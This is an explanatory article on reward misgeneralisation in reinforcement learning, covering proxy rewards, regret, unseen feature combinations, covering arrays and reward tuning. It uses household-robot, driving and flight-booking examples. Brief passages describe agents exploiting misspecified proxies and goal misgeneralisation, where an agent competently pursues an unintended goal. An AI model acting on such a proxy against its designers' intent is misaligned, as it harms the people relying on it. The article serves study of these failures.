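# Reward misgeneralisation under new combinations of features in reinforcement learning

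## Reward functions, features and what counts as a new combination

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts and receives numerical rewards. A reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to states, actions or whole courses of behaviour, and the agent is trained or programmed to make their total as large as possible. A designer typically drafts a reward function, watches what the agent does in a few environments, adjusts the function until the behaviour looks right, and then deploys the agent in different ones.

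Reward misgeneralisation occurs when a reward function ranks behaviour correctly in the environments where the designer tuned it, but wrongly in new ones. This can happen even if the agent is fully competent and the reward function is unchanged, because the situation is different. Sometimes the only difference is that two familiar features appear together for the first time.

### Markov decision processes and linear rewards

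The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues write it as M = ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩ in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). S is the set of states the environment can be in, A is the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r is the reward function, and H is the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Some authors leave out H and shrink later rewards by a discount factor instead, which doesn't affect the argument.

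A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

A real home has far too many states for a designer to price one by one, so rewards usually depend on features: measured properties such as time taken or distance to a person. The feature vector φ(ξ) lists the value of each feature over a trajectory. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

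r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

Suppose a household robot's reward function has two features, minutes taken and metres of carpet dripped on, with weights of −1 and −2. A trip that takes three minutes and wets one metre of carpet scores −5.

Linear reward functions are still in use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, build them for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. The linear form is less restrictive than it seems, because a feature can be any measurable quantity the designer thinks to include, even the product of two others.

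### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The true reward is the reward function that would express what the designer wants in every environment. The proxy reward is the one the designer writes instead. The usual explanation for the difference, given in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is that a designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

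The true reward is partly an assumption made for convenience. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, assume that one set of weights produces the desired behaviour in every environment, but people's wishes may not be that consistent. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by writing both the agent's reward function and the true reward themselves. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains a small box-pushing game whose reward function gives reward only for reaching a goal. A separate performance function, which serves as the true reward, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot undo either.

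Having a language model write the reward function does not reliably make it match the intended reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a model extremely detailed descriptions of the reward they intended, but the function it wrote was often no better aligned with that reward than one written without any description. They measured alignment by comparing how the intended and generated functions ranked 500 trajectories from the task environment, so the result does not cover any further problems a new environment would cause.

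Training environments are those in which the designer tunes the reward or trains the agent, and deployment environments are those the agent encounters afterwards. He and Dragan describe the tuning as a loop in which the designer finds weights that work in a few environments, encounters another where they fail, adds it to the collection and revises the weights. This loop may continue after deployment.

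Regret is the true reward of the best available trajectory minus the true reward of the trajectory the agent chooses using the proxy. Suppose the household robot has to carry a dripping mop bucket to the bathroom. The true weights are −1 per minute and −2 per metre of wet carpet. The designer sets the time weight correctly but sets the carpet weight to −0.1.

| Home | Route | Minutes | Metres of wet carpet | True reward | Proxy reward |
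| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Across the carpet | 4 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| Training | Over the tiles | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| New | Across the carpet | 2 | 5 | −12 | −2.5 |
| New | Over the tiles | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

In the training home, the tiled route has the highest return under both reward functions, so regret is zero. In the new home, the carpet is a short cut, and crossing it has the highest return under the proxy. The robot therefore crosses the carpet and gets a true return of −12 when −4 was available, so regret is 8.

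The proxy was already wrong by 9.5 points on the carpet route in the training home, but the error did not change the choice of route. A designer who tunes by watching behaviour would therefore have had no reason to adjust that weight. Every value in the new home had also occurred before (two and four minutes, zero and five metres of wet carpet), and only the pairings are new.

### How the problem took shape

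Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined a good reward function relative to a set of environments. Given an agent, a distribution of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness. In one of their experiments, a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid gained fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and it could not eat while thirsty. They searched 3,240 reward functions, and the best one penalised thirst, although water was not part of the fitness function. A good reward function therefore need not resemble the goal it serves, and its form depends partly on the environment.

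Follow-up work by the same group turned this into the reward design problem, which is to choose the proxy that leads to the best behaviour, given a true reward, a model of the world and a model of how the agent will behave. This formulation assumes that the designer makes no mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses mistakes that designers do make. It argues that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption.

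Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the two lines of work a year later. They assumed that the designer solves the reward design problem only approximately, and only for the environments considered at the time. A proxy reward is then good evidence of the behaviour the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything absent from them. Their method, inverse reward design, uses this idea to estimate which other reward functions the designer might have meant.

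### Four ways for a situation to be new

Suppose the designer tuned the household robot in one flat and then sold it to other families. A situation in their homes can be new in at least four ways.

A familiar feature can take an extreme value. In the flat, the robot carried between one and four plates per trip, and the reward function rewarded each plate moved and penalised each trip. The weights worked in that range, but they are a poor guide after a party, when there are thirty plates and the same weights favour carrying them all in one stack.

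Familiar features can also occur in a new combination. The mop bucket is the mild case, where the reward function has the right form and one wrong weight. The problem is worse when the worth of one feature depends on the value of another, which is called an interaction. Suppose the designer tuned the reward for vacuuming on afternoons when everybody was awake, and for silent chores while the baby slept. Let n be 1 when the vacuum cleaner is on, and b be 1 when the baby is asleep. Under the linear reward w₁n + w₂b, switching on the vacuum cleaner changes the total by w₁ whether or not the baby is asleep, so no choice of weights can make vacuuming good when the baby is awake and bad when the baby is asleep. The designer needs a third feature, the product n·b, but nothing that happened in the flat during tuning showed this. If the worths of two features simply add, a linear reward with correct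 weights will handle any combination of them, including new ones.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a numerical example to distinguish new combinations from extreme values. An agent trains with friction from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values that never occurred together, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 0.2, outside the training range, is extrapolation. The survey ranks extrapolation as harder, and adds that new combinations would be easier if friction and gravity had varied together in training. This ranking concerns trained policies and may not apply to hand-written rewards, where a missing interaction between features can do as much damage as an extreme value.

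Features that always occurred together in training can occur separately after deployment. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns its reward function from demonstrations in which a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person wants to keep liquids away from anything water would ruin, but in the demonstrations that object is always a laptop, so "avoid laptops" fits them equally well. If the robot learns "avoid laptops", its reward function in another family's home will penalise carrying a dry book past a laptop but not carrying a full glass over a phone. Optimisation can make such a mistake worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward learned from human preferences into a true part and a spurious part. If the relationship between the two changes after deployment, optimising the reward can push behaviour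 towards outcomes that score well on the spurious part but are unacceptable.

Finally, the new home may contain something the designer never represented, such as a rabbit. The effect depends on how the robot computes its features. If the rabbit affects none of them, its effective weight is zero and the robot receives no penalty for running it over. If the camera software sorts every object into a known category, it may classify the rabbit as a cushion and give it the cushion's weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a terrain classifier produces an arbitrary score for lava. Learned rewards have the same weakness. Amin and colleagues note that a reward function trained on scenes with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to scenes with modelling clay.

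Which of these cases a situation falls under depends on the designer's list of features. A baby being asleep is one of the two features in a new combination if "asleep" is on the list, and an unrepresented feature if it is not. The laptop problem would largely have gone away if the list had included sensitivity to water.

### Errors in the reward and errors in the policy

None of this requires the reward function to change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components, any of which can differ between training and deployment:

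- the initial state, p(s₀), which includes the layout and the objects present at the start
- the observation the agent receives, p(o | s)
- the way the policy's implementation selects actions, p(a | s, o)
- the response of the environment, p(s′ | s, a)
- the reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift in the reward mechanism means that the same event earns a different reward. In one experiment, the rewards changed midway through training from −10 for an obstacle and +10 for the target to −1 and +1. In the mop bucket example, the reward mechanism stays the same and only the floor plan differs, which counts as a change in the initial state. Regret still rises from 0 to 8.

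The taxonomy has one reward mechanism and no separate true reward, which matters for anyone who monitors an agent by the reward it collects. The robot with the bucket earns a proxy reward of −2 in the training home and −2.5 in the new one, a change few engineers would investigate, but its true reward drops from −2 to −12.

An agent can also fail in a new environment when its reward function is correct. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from a correct objective combined with poor training data or a model that is not expressive enough. Driving results that Wibowo and colleagues compiled from an earlier benchmark look like the second kind of failure. Seven methods trained policies on simulated highways, and the benchmark tested those policies on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. The smallest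 loss was about 58% of the training score, and the other six methods lost more than 80%. These percentages are approximate because the training scores come from published graphs, and some of the loss may reflect harder roads. But the policies scored badly on the same reward function they were trained with, and a fault in that function would not explain the low scores.

In principle, we can tell the two errors apart by comparing the reward of the bad behaviour with that of a good alternative that was available. If the bad behaviour has the higher reward, the reward function is at fault. If the good alternative has the higher reward and the agent still did not choose it, the policy is at fault. Some policy errors are due to incompetence, as those in the driving results may be, but in goal misgeneralisation the agent competently pursues an unintended goal even though its reward function was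 correct.

Researchers can keep policy errors out of an experiment by having the agent plan afresh in each environment instead of relying on a trained policy. He and Dragan do this and assume that the planner and the world model work, so any remaining failure comes from the reward function. The discussion below is mainly about such failures, but it also covers goal misgeneralisation, a further problem that arises in trained agents.

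## Why designers cannot list every combination in advance

The household robot's reward function went wrong on combinations of features that its designer never saw during tuning, such as a vacuum cleaner running while the baby slept. An obvious remedy is to list every combination in advance and check the reward function on each one.

Suppose the designer describes each situation with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is wet and whether guests are present. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At one minute per combination, the designer would need about two years of nonstop work. With 30 features, it would take about 2,000 years. If the 20 features had five levels each instead of two, there would be about 95 trillion combinations.

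There are far fewer combinations to list if designers consider only a few features at a time. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 ways to choose two, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 760 settings in total. There are 1,140 ways to choose three, with eight settings each, which makes 9,120. In general, k yes-or-no features have 2ᵗ × C(k, t) settings of t features at a time, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t features from k.

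In their model of reward design, He and Dragan assume that the designer has more development environments than anyone could test exhaustively. Their example is all the environments in a driving dataset of several million miles.

### Covering every pair in eight tests

Software engineers have the same problem, since a program with 20 on-off settings also has 1,048,576 configurations. One of their tools is the covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings appears at least once. It saves work because each test gives all 20 settings a value and so covers 190 pairs of values.

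The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, publishes a five-test array that covers all pairs of four binary variables. With household features as the variables, it looks like this:

| Test | Vacuum on | Baby asleep | Floor wet | Guests present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
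| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The table has only five of the 16 possible rows, but any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The designer would have encountered the vacuum cleaner and the sleeping baby in tests 4 and 5.

Eight tests are enough to cover all pairs of 20 features. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) shows that n tests can cover all pairs of at most C(n−1, ⌈n/2⌉) features, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Seven tests can therefore handle up to 15 features, and eight can handle up to 35. Even 100 features need only ten tests, because the number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of features.

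Eight tests are enough to cover all four "yes"/"no" combinations of every pair among 20 features. In test 1, every feature is "no". Over the other seven tests, each feature has its own pattern of four "yes" and three "no" answers. There are 35 such patterns, enough for 20 features. Any two features are both "no" in test 1. They are both "yes" in at least one other test, because two sets of four tests cannot fit into seven without overlapping. Since their patterns differ but contain equally many "yes" answers, each feature is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no".

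Covering pairs is useful only if pairs cause most failures, as they apparently do in software. The evidence began with a 2001 paper on medical device software, in which one to four interacting variables triggered the failures, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. Later work extended this to thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the "interaction rule". One or two factors cause most failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and all or nearly all involve at most six. Covering six-way combinations still takes a manageable number of tests. For 16 binary features, the smallest array that covers every setting of any six features has between 120 and 179 tests, by the bounds that Lawrence and colleagues list, compared with 65,536 complete combinations. NIST warns that no such test set guarantees finding every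 defect.

Engineers who choose tests by judgement tend to miss some combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) describes a set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software that still missed some pairs of values. At the train maker Bombardier Transportation, manually written tests covered on average 78.6% of two-way combinations, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations.

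Covering arrays will probably be less effective for testing reward functions than for testing software. The interaction rule describes faults in code, and a designer's preferences might depend on interactions among more features than a typical bug does. A software test also normally comes with an expected output, whereas the designer of a reward function has to judge the agent's behaviour. Because the agent chooses its own trajectory, the designer can set up the right environment and still not test the intended combination. For example, a robot placed in a home with a sleeping baby may spend the test washing dishes and never vacuum while the baby is asleep. Even when the right combination does occur, the error in the reward function may be too small to change what the agent does, as with the mop bucket in the training home.

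### Measuring what the training environments left out

Instead of covering everything, a designer can ask how much of what the agent meets after deployment was missing beforehand. *Combinatorial coverage difference* is a family of measures for this. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines one of them, set difference combinatorial coverage, as

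SDCCᵗ(D_T, D_S) = |D_Tᵗ \ D_Sᵗ| / |D_Tᵗ|

Here D_S is the training data and D_T is the deployment data. D_Sᵗ and D_Tᵗ are the sets of t-way value combinations that occur in each. The backslash removes from the deployment set the combinations that also occur in training, so the result is the share of deployment combinations that are new.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a small driving simulation with snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but no snow under sunny skies. If deployment contains all three combinations, the one-way difference is zero, because each individual value occurred in training. The two-way difference is one third, because one of the three combinations did not.

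The two homes in the mop bucket example differ more, because the new home swapped both pairings of minutes and wet carpet. The one-way difference is again zero, but the two-way difference is 100%.

The coverage difference between two data sets depends on which one is compared against the other, so it can explain results that the quantity of data does not. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and several co-authors, describes two collections of satellite images, one of 21,151 and one of 10,849, used to train models to detect aircraft. Only the model trained on the larger collection lost accuracy when tested on the other. This would make sense if the smaller collection contained combinations that the larger one lacked, and according to the abstract, the coverage difference could have predicted the result.

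Checking only whether a combination occurred is a crude test, since a model may learn little from a single example. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often combinations occurred in an open-source dataset, and trained several classical machine learning algorithms on it. As the frequencies became more uneven, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and adding data did not necessarily remove the effect. This was a pilot study, so it mainly shows that a coverage score should not be treated as a prediction of performance.

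The measure has two further drawbacks for reward design. A designer needs deployment data to compute it, and that data may not exist until the agent is at work. The measure also tracks novelty, and a new combination may be harmless. If the designer had set the carpet weight correctly, the robot with the bucket would have chosen the tiles in the new home despite a two-way difference of 100%.

### When 20 weights are enough

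That last point supports a serious objection to counting combinations, which is that the designer doesn't need to list them if the reward formula is right. Designers write a reward function as a formula so that it gives a number to situations nobody has considered. A linear reward with 20 weights, for example, gives a number to all 1,048,576 combinations.

Multi-attribute utility theory studies how to score outcomes with several valued properties, such as the price, size and location of a house. Peter Fishburn proved its central result in 1965, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it widely known in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The result is that a person's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, exactly when the attributes are *additively independent*, meaning that the person's preferences among gambles depend only on how likely each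 value of each attribute is, and not on which values occur together.

We can test for additive independence with a coin flip. In gamble A, heads means the vacuum cleaner runs while the baby sleeps, and tails means it is off while the baby is awake. In gamble B, heads means it runs while the baby is awake, and tails means it is off while the baby sleeps. Both gambles give a 50% chance of vacuuming and a 50% chance of a sleeping baby. Someone with additively independent preferences would be indifferent between them, but most parents would choose B.

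In symbols, let u(n, b) be the worth of a situation, with n = 1 for vacuuming and b = 1 for a sleeping baby. Indifference requires u(1,1) + u(0,0) = u(1,0) + u(0,1). The size of the interaction is the amount by which this fails:

I = u(1,1) − u(1,0) − u(0,1) + u(0,0)

If I is zero for every pair of features, whatever the values of the others, 20 weights settle everything. If some pairs interact, the designer can add a product term for each pair, up to 190 of them. Preferences that depend on three features at once need triple products, and so on:

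| Largest group of features that interact | New terms | Total weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (additive) | 20 | 20 |
| Two | 190 | 210 |
| Three | 1,140 | 1,350 |
| Four | 4,845 | 6,195 |
| Six | 38,760 | 60,459 |
| All 20 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

The last row lets every combination have its own worth. It has one fewer weight than there are combinations because the all-"no" situation can serve as the zero point. The formula is then almost exactly as long as the list, so the objection fails completely. If preferences followed the pattern of software faults, with no interactions among more than six features, the designer would still have to set 60,459 weights.

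### Speed on a wet road

A single missing interaction can cause a serious failure. Suppose the designer of a self-driving car rewards it based on two features, speed (slow or fast) and road surface (dry or wet). The designer watches the car drive at both speeds on dry roads but only slowly on wet ones, and chooses weights that match the true value of all three cases. Driving fast gets +3 for the time it saves, and a wet road gets −1.

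| Situation | Seen in tuning | True worth | Additive reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, dry | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, dry | yes | +3 | +3 |
| Slow, wet | yes | −1 | −1 |
| Fast, wet | no | −10 | +2 |

On a wet road, the additive reward is higher for driving fast (+2) than for driving slowly (−1), so the car speeds up, and the regret is 9. The interaction is −10 − 3 + 1 + 0 = −12, which is larger in magnitude than either weight. The three cases seen in tuning don't reveal it because they fit the additive formula perfectly.

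As with the vacuum cleaner and the sleeping baby, the designer has to add a product term, here speed multiplied by wetness, because changing the two weights does not help.

A better choice of feature can have the same effect. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take μ as 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one. Speeding up from 50 to 80 km/h then adds about 22 metres of braking distance on the dry road and about 38 metres on the wet one. If the designer gives driving fast +3 and each metre of braking distance −0.1, speeding up changes the total reward by about +0.8 on the dry road and −0.8 on the wet one. The reward is linear in its features but still ranks fast and slow driving correctly in both conditions, because the formula for braking distance already includes the interaction between speed and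 friction.

The objection is partly right, because a good feature can replace many entries in the list. But a designer who thinks of braking distance already knows that speed and wetness matter together, and learned this from physics and driving experience, not from the three tuning cases.

### Which cases settle the rest

If the designer has the right features, including any products of features, how many cases must somebody judge to work out the reward for every other combination?

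In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study when a person's ratings of some examples of an AI system's behaviour are enough to determine the true return of every possible trajectory. They assume that this return is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person rates each example by applying the same weights to the features they believe are present. They prove that the ratings are enough if every possible trajectory's feature vector can be formed by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed feature vectors of the rated examples.

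In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. Her enjoyment of a story depends on four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These are four independent equations in four unknowns, and the only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, +2 for non-linear storytelling, +1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. We can now score stories that Alice has never heard. For example, a scary story with rule-breaking and no moral would get −1. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. If we already know that children's weights for scariness and moral lessons are equal and opposite, we only need the ratings of stories 1, 2 and 4.

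The theorem also explains the failure on the wet road. Each case can be written as (speed, wetness). The tuning cases (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the unseen case (1, 1), so if the reward is additive, they fix its value at +2. Adding the product of speed and wetness as a third feature turns the tuning cases into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and driving fast on a wet road into (1, 1, 1). The tuning cases do not span this vector, so they do not determine its reward. Whether they are enough therefore depends on an assumption about how the features interact, which cannot be tested on those cases.

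A covering array of eight tests includes every pair of feature values, so it is good for exposing a surprising combination, but determining the reward's weights takes many more judgements. If the designer rates each test with one number, the result is eight equations, whereas an additive reward has 20 unknown weights and one with all pairwise interactions has 210. A designer who tunes by trial and error usually has even less information, because they judge only whether the behaviour looks right and don't give it an exact number.

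Additivity does not guarantee success either, even if every individual value has appeared. Suppose that in the simulation with snow under clouds and dry roads under sun, the first is worth −4 and the second 0. Snow might lower the worth by 4 while clouds have no effect, or clouds might lower it by 4 while snow has no effect. Both explanations fit, but the first predicts −4 for snow under sun and the second predicts 0. Including a dry road under clouds would decide between them.

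Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a precise boundary for this kind of inference. Their main subject is image classification, and their running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. If a model trains on three of the four groups, the missing one follows by arithmetic:

(waterbird, land) = (landbird, land) − (landbird, water) + (waterbird, water)

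They call the set of combinations reachable in this way the *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations. They prove that a model whose attributes contribute additively can extrapolate to everything in the hull, but not beyond it. The hull grows very quickly with the number of training combinations, which is encouraging for a designer whose preferences are additive. But the same arithmetic, 3 − 0 + (−1), produced the +2 for driving fast on a wet road, and it is reliable only when the additive assumption is true.

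Features are often continuous, and their effects need not be linear. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) prove that models of the form f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature or small group of features, can extrapolate to new joint distributions under two conditions. First, the distribution of each feature or group, taken separately, must not shift much between training and deployment. Second, the covariance of the features must be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost predictable from a weighted sum of the others. Snow and cloud in the simulation break the second condition because one always accompanies the other.

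Because each function may take a group of features, a designer could put speed and wetness in one group and allow any interaction between them. The distribution of that pair would then have to stay roughly the same, so the designer would need training examples of fast driving on wet roads. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised. They also note that without further assumptions about the shift, even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the range of their training data.

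Interactions can sometimes be predicted from features seen one at a time. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show how to predict the effect of drug combinations from trials of single drugs. Their model adds separate effects to interaction terms of the form g(β·x + noise), where β·x is a weighted sum of the doses and g is a curve. Because the noise is added before g is applied, it pushes the input beyond the range that a single drug could reach, and the spread of patients' responses reveals the curve's shape there. The single-drug data then determine the response to every combination within the range of doses tested, provided that certain conditions hold, including that the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise.

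This is an exception to the rule that interactions cannot be detected until the features occur together. But it probably offers little help with a hand-written reward function, because the method draws its extra information from random variation in responses, and a designer who writes down a weight of +3 supplies none. Noisy human ratings might supply it, but the noise would have to enter in the way the model requires. Šola and colleagues also note that their neural-network implementation does not enforce all the assumptions of the theory.

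In most reward functions, plausibly, most features simply add up and a few pairs interact strongly. If three of the 190 pairs interact, the designer needs only 23 weights, but there are 1,125,180 ways to choose the three pairs. The designer will find some of these pairs by common sense, and an agent can learn others by asking the designer well-chosen questions. It is also feasible to list all 760 pairs of values. The number of combinations is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears if interactions rarely go beyond pairs.

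### Missing features and rare combinations

However well the reward function generalises over its features, the counts above assume a fixed list that may be incomplete. A twenty-first yes-or-no feature doubles the combinations to 2,097,152 and adds 80 pairs of values. The larger difficulty is that the designer may not know the feature exists. If nobody recorded whether the baby is asleep, a flat with a sleeping baby and one where the baby is awake have identical feature values. A covering array will not systematically vary that feature, and the coverage difference between the two flats will be zero.

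A person can miss even a feature that is on the list. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates blocks of computer code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The ratings then don't constrain the weight for vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one does. Adding a block in which the person does spot the vulnerability fixes the problem, but no extra rating can fix it for a feature absent from the model.

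Dangerous combinations may also be rare. Suppose that four conditions each occur on 1% of car journeys, independently of one another. All four then occur together on one journey in 100 million. After ten million journeys, the chance that no car has met the combination is still about 90%. The combination is more common if the conditions tend to occur together, as darkness and ice do, but a designer cannot rely on this.

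NIST's *Autonomous Systems* argues that hours of testing or miles driven don't adequately measure how thoroughly a self-driving car has been tested. It cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Simulation can help because engineers can stage rare combinations deliberately. In a 2023 comparison that NIST quotes, three-way combinatorial tests of automated driving systems found all the listed types of fault, while random and search-based tests did not find them all in every experiment. Such tests can only cover conditions that somebody has put into the simulator.

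The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved ordinary features of traffic in an unfamiliar combination. A test vehicle under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. The technical faults it described concern perception and prediction, and it did not find that the reward function was to blame.

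## How tuning on a few environments leaves the reward undetermined

A designer who cannot check every combination of features usually tunes the reward function on a few environments. They run the agent, change a weight or add a feature when something looks wrong, and stop when the behaviour looks right in all of those environments.

Most practitioners seem to design reward functions by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

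In each run, the designer sees only the trajectory the agent chose. If that trajectory is the right one, the designer learns that it scores higher than the alternatives. The designer doesn't learn how much higher it scores, or whether the reward function ranks the alternatives correctly among themselves. Both matter when the best option is no longer available or a new one appears.

### Buying flights for Alice

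*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a software agent that buys plane tickets. Its user, Alice, wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her true weights are therefore −1 per dollar, −5 per stop and −3 for an overnight flight, although she has never written them down.

Alice starts with a weight of −1 on price and zero on everything else. The agent picks a $6 flight with a stop, even though there is a nonstop flight for $7. She gives stops a weight of −5, and the agent now picks the $7 flight, so she considers the job done. But the weight on overnight flights is still zero, and she hasn't noticed because the agent never wrongly picked one. On her next trip there is a cheaper overnight flight, and the agent buys it.

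To see what the tuning settled, suppose Alice tuned the agent on flights A, B and C below and later needs to choose between D, E and F.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Overnight | True reward | Tuned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (tuning) | $6 | 1 | no | −11 | −11 |
| B (tuning) | $7 | 0 | no | −7 | −7 |
| C (tuning) | $9 | 0 | yes | −12 | −9 |
| D (new) | $5 | 0 | yes | −8 | −5 |
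| E (new) | $7 | 0 | no | −7 | −7 |
| F (new) | $4 | 1 | no | −9 | −9 |

From the new flights, the tuned agent buys D, but Alice would have wanted E, so the regret is $1. In general, the agent accepts an overnight flight for any saving, while Alice would want at least $3 off. The regret is therefore largest, at almost $3, when the overnight flight is only a few cents cheaper.

The tuning set included an overnight flight, flight C, but this made no difference because the agent already avoided it for being the most expensive.

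### The feasible reward set

How many other reward functions would have satisfied Alice? Let the weight on stops be −s and the weight on overnight flights be −o. We can fix the price weight at −1, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which flight scores highest. The agent picks flight B if it scores higher than both A and C:

−7 > −6 − s, so s > 1

−7 > −9 − o, so o > −2

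Any pair of weights that meets these two conditions produces the behaviour Alice accepted. The overnight weight could be a heavy penalty, zero or even a small bonus. Alice set the weight on stops to −5 because that reflected her preference, but the agent would have bought the same flight with −2 or −500.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, define the feasible reward set as all the reward functions that produce the desired trajectory in a given environment:

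F_ε(M, ξ) = {w : d(ξ, ξ*_w) ≤ ε}

Here M is the environment, ξ is the desired trajectory, and ξ*_w is the trajectory with the highest reward under the weights w. The distance between two trajectories is d, and ε is the largest distance the designer will tolerate. For flights, ε is zero, since the agent either buys the right ticket or does not. With several training environments, only the weights in every environment's feasible set remain.

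By definition, the reward functions in this set all lead to the same choices on the tuning flights, but they can lead to different choices on any others. The three reward functions below all lead the agent to buy flight B during tuning, but each leads it to buy a different flight afterwards.

| Weight on a stop | Weight on an overnight flight | Choice among A, B and C | Choice among D, E and F | Regret |
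| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0 | B | D | $1 |
| −5 | −3 | B | E | $0 |
| −2 | −3 | B | F | $2 |

Alice can shrink the set by also tuning on the new flights and requiring the agent to choose E. This requires o > 2 and s > 3, which rules out the first and third rows. But neither penalty has an upper limit yet. For example, an agent that avoids every overnight flight behaves the same whether the penalty is 3 or 3,000.

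To find an upper limit on o, Alice needs a case where an overnight flight is the right choice. Suppose a nonstop overnight flight costs $3 and a nonstop daytime flight costs $7. She would take the overnight flight, which is worth −6 to her, while the daytime flight is worth −7, so o must be less than 4. Designers who tune only until nothing bad happens will tend to miss such cases and may set penalties far too high. This causes no trouble until the agent has a good reason to do something penalised.

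Mindermann and colleagues' remedy is for the agent to ask Alice well-chosen questions about flights she would not normally buy.

### One reward for each environment

Designers usually look for a single set of weights that works in all the training environments. Ratner and colleagues write that this can be frustrating because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. They propose that the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. Software then uses these functions as evidence about a single true reward, and the robot plans with the average of the likely candidates for that reward.

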